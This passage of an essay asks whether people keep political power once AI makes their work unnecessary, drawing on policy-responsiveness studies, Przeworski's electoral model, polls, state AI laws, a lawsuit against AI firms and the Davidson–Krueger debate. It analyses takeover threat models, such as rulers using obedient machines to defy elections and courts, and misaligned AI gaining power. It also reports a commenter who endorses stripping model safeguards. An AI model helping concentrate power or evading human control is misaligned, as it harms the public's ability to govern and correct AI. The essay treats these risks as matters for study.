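The most serious reply to the example of pensioners is that people still run the state. Clerks count pensioners' votes, judges uphold their legal rights, and soldiers accept the government pensioners help elect. The example shows that one group can have power without being needed while the state depends on other people, but not that a whole population could. It does suggest that workers who lose their jobs early in the transition could keep a lot of political influence, provided they keep voting and the state still needs everyone else.

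### Whose wishes become policy

The right to vote does not guarantee people much influence. In *Affluence and Influence* (2012), the political scientist Martin Gilens found that when rich and poor Americans disagreed, policy tended to match what the rich wanted. His method gives a similar result for Norwegian polls taken between 1966 and 2014, even though Norway has strong unions, low inequality, public funding for parties and a ban on political advertising on television.

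The method excludes proposals on which rich and poor largely agree, because poor people can look influential just by wanting what the rich want. For the remaining Norwegian proposals, the probability that the government would adopt a change within four years was 13% when support among people near the top of the income scale was low and 59% when it was high. For people near the bottom, the figures were 28% and 33%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When middle earners disagreed with the rich, they had little more influence than the poor.

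Poor Norwegians had influence over economic policy, perhaps because the unions and the Labour Party promoted their interests, or because oil money made it easier to please everyone. Education mattered more than income, since policy tracked the wishes of highly educated people on low incomes but not those of rich people with little education. These are only correlations, and politicians shape public opinion as well as follow it.

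People living on a share of AI's income could therefore have some influence without being rich. But Norway's unions are strong in large part because their members can stop work. Educated people may do well because most ministers are educated too, which would help them less if ministers left the decisions to AI. People might keep the vote and still lose most disputes with the owners of AI.

### What makes a vote count

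An election removes a government only if the government agrees to leave. Political scientist Adam Przeworski's *Democracy and the Market* (1991) argues that losing parties accept defeat because they have a fair chance of winning later and fighting would be risky.

Suppose a party values a term in office now at 1, and each later term 20% less than the one before. If it accepts defeat now and can expect to win half of all later elections, its future terms are worth 2. Seizing power and keeping it forever is worth 5, and a failed attempt is worth nothing. Seizing power is therefore worth the risk only if the chance of success is above 40%.

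This calculation doesn't depend directly on voters' work, but the chance of success depends on whether soldiers and officials would cooperate. The party leaves office if the risk that they will refuse keeps the chance at 20%, but stays if obedient machines raise it to 60%. Przeworski has also suggested that an election gives each side an idea of who would win a civil war, because the side with more voters probably has more people who can fight. Robot soldiers would break this connection between votes and fighting strength.

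Elections can still remove governments, and most American voters want AI to slow down. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same figure for "too fast", 63%, for February.

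Public opinion this lopsided had still not produced a federal law by November. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks it would give China an advantage. Voters also find it hard to reward or punish a party over AI, because few of them think either party handles it better (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). That could change now that the Democrats, who stress the need for regulation, have won control of Congress.

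Some states have passed AI laws without voters having to threaten a strike. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which OpenAI took in every 13 minutes at its August revenue rate. Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut's AI Responsibility Act Brings New Rules for Developers and Businesses* (2026) describes a law signed in May that protects whistleblowers who work on the most advanced models. That protection will achieve less as AI replaces the staff who would blow the whistle.

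### What makes a court ruling count

Courts can help people who are neither numerous nor needed. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the groups argue that it is unlawful to develop superintelligence or to have AI systems improve themselves, and quote the companies' executives on the dangers.

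The court had not ruled when the groups announced the case, and they may find it hard to win such a sweeping order. Even their right to sue depends on economic loss, because since 2004 private parties have been able to use this law only if the practice they object to cost them money or property. California's supreme court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by spending its own resources to counter the practice. A person with no income or property would have more trouble meeting it.

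A court also needs someone to enforce its rulings. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used state troops to keep nine black students out of a high school in Little Rock, although a federal court had ordered the school to admit them. The students got in after President Eisenhower sent about 1,000 paratroopers. If machines did the paratroopers' job, courts would depend on whoever commanded the machines, and would be weakest in a case against that person. A president who defies a court today has to worry that officials will obey the court instead. A president would have the same worry about machines only if their developers built them to obey courts and the president could not change them.

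### How far moral concern would protect people

People sometimes make large sacrifices for others they do not need. After Britain abolished its own slave trade in 1807, it spent 60 years trying to suppress other countries' slave trades, even though enslaved Africans had no vote in Britain and British sugar planters profited from slavery. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that this effort cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year.

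People usually spend much less on helping distant people. Rich donor countries gave about a third of 1% of their national income in foreign aid in 2024. If AI grew the world economy to 100 times its present size, the same share of it would be nearly $5,000 a year for every person now alive, which is more than many people live on today. But the money would buy little if AI's demand for land and energy had pushed up the price of food.

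But people who depend on others' generosity cannot force them to keep giving. In 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency and cancelled most of the agency's programmes. Concern can also give way when it conflicts with what people want. Many people say they care about animal suffering, but humans kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food.

People can try to win over those in power, but even persuasion may have relied partly on being needed. A comment on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson's reply to Kulveit and colleagues, gives the example of Voltaire. French aristocrats read him although he attacked their privileges, because hardly anyone else was as witty. They might have preferred equally witty writing that flattered them, and AI could write as much of that as they wanted. The commenter was still fairly hopeful, because engaging writing would be so cheap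 that people arguing for human interests might be able to compete with 1% of the funding.

People care about one another without being forced to, so moral concern could survive even if machines replaced every soldier and official. But it would protect people only if the machines or those who controlled them had it.

### Arguments that never relied on people being needed

Some safety arguments pass the replacement test because they don't assume that anyone needs human work. The clearest case is alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. If it succeeds, AI will not turn on the people who control it, whether or not people still have jobs. AI could even do much of the research.

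Kulveit noted in his exchange with Davidson that an aligned system still has to take its instructions from somebody. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems serve the president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship. In both cases the public would be safer from rogue AI, but alignment alone would not give the public control over the company or government that the AI obeys.

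Dario Amodei's plan to deny autocracies advanced chips also doesn't assume that people stay economically necessary, because it relies on control of the supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, although AIs that do engineering cheaply might help a rival build its own machines sooner. The governments and companies along the supply chain hold this power, and voters share in it only if they can control their governments by some other means.

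Rivalry between states could also restrain AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and might therefore hold back. Heads of government and their armed forces could make and carry out this threat without the public's help. The threat might protect a population from a foreign power, but not from its own rulers.

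Rivalry may also fail to restrain anyone. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors imagines several neighbouring states in an arms race, each with a perfectly loyal AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, or they might compete to be the first to commit to a threat. The co-author is unsure which, because nobody knows whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

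One commenter on *ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, a post by Kulveit's co-author David Krueger, would judge every safety measure by whether it spreads AI's power or concentrates it. On that basis, the commenter sees nothing wrong with people stealing models or removing their safeguards. This approach takes the public's lack of power seriously, but it would also give criminals access to dangerous systems. Most other people would benefit less, because they don't own the computers needed to run a leading model at scale.

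### Whether everyone could lose power

Davidson thinks the most convincing stories of disempowerment involve either misaligned AI or a few people gaining the power that everyone else loses. He accepts that states would have less reason to serve citizens whose work they did not need, but he doubts that competition would go on to disempower the people at the top. Truthful AI systems would warn them in time. Perhaps only dozens of people would have to agree to stop the process, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

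In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud, another of Kulveit's co-authors, offers a precedent for elites losing out. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. But they lost ground to other people, including factory owners and eventually voters, so the example fits Davidson's picture of power moving between people at least as well as it fits a future in which nobody has any power.

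Krueger replied to Davidson that leaders might see the danger and go ahead anyway. A leader could accept a bargain that made him rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI would do as it pleased. Other leaders would then have to accept similar bargains or fall behind. Even if they all wanted to cooperate, they might not agree on how to divide the gains.

Davidson objected that this story still involves misalignment, because the leader could have handed over to an AI that represented his interests. Krueger disagreed, but said his main worry was that safe AI might perform much worse than unsafe AI. Companies could know how to build a safe system and still not use it, for fear of losing to a rival. In his post, he compares AI to a button that pays $1 million each time someone presses it but has a 1% chance of destroying the world. If 100 people each press it once, the world has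 only a 37% chance of surviving.

Davidson agrees that competition could push people to hand power to misaligned AI, so part of the dispute is about whether to call this misalignment or gradual disempowerment. Davidson and Krueger differ more over whether leaders with good advice could agree to hold back. Davidson's view that they could is more plausible if two governments control the best AI, and Krueger's is more plausible if 20 companies in several countries do. Either way, most of the public would already have lost its economic power, and the disagreement matters mainly for how to respond. Legal limits on a few powerful people might be enough if Davidson is right, but if Krueger is right, rival companies and states would also need agreements they could enforce on one another.

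Misaligned AI would also be more dangerous once it no longer had to keep human workers alive. One commenter on Davidson's post compared this to governments with terrible aims, most of which have needed their people and have not killed or starved a large share of them. One exception was the Khmer Rouge, which needed Cambodians to grow rice but caused the deaths of about a fifth or more of them between 1975 and 1979.
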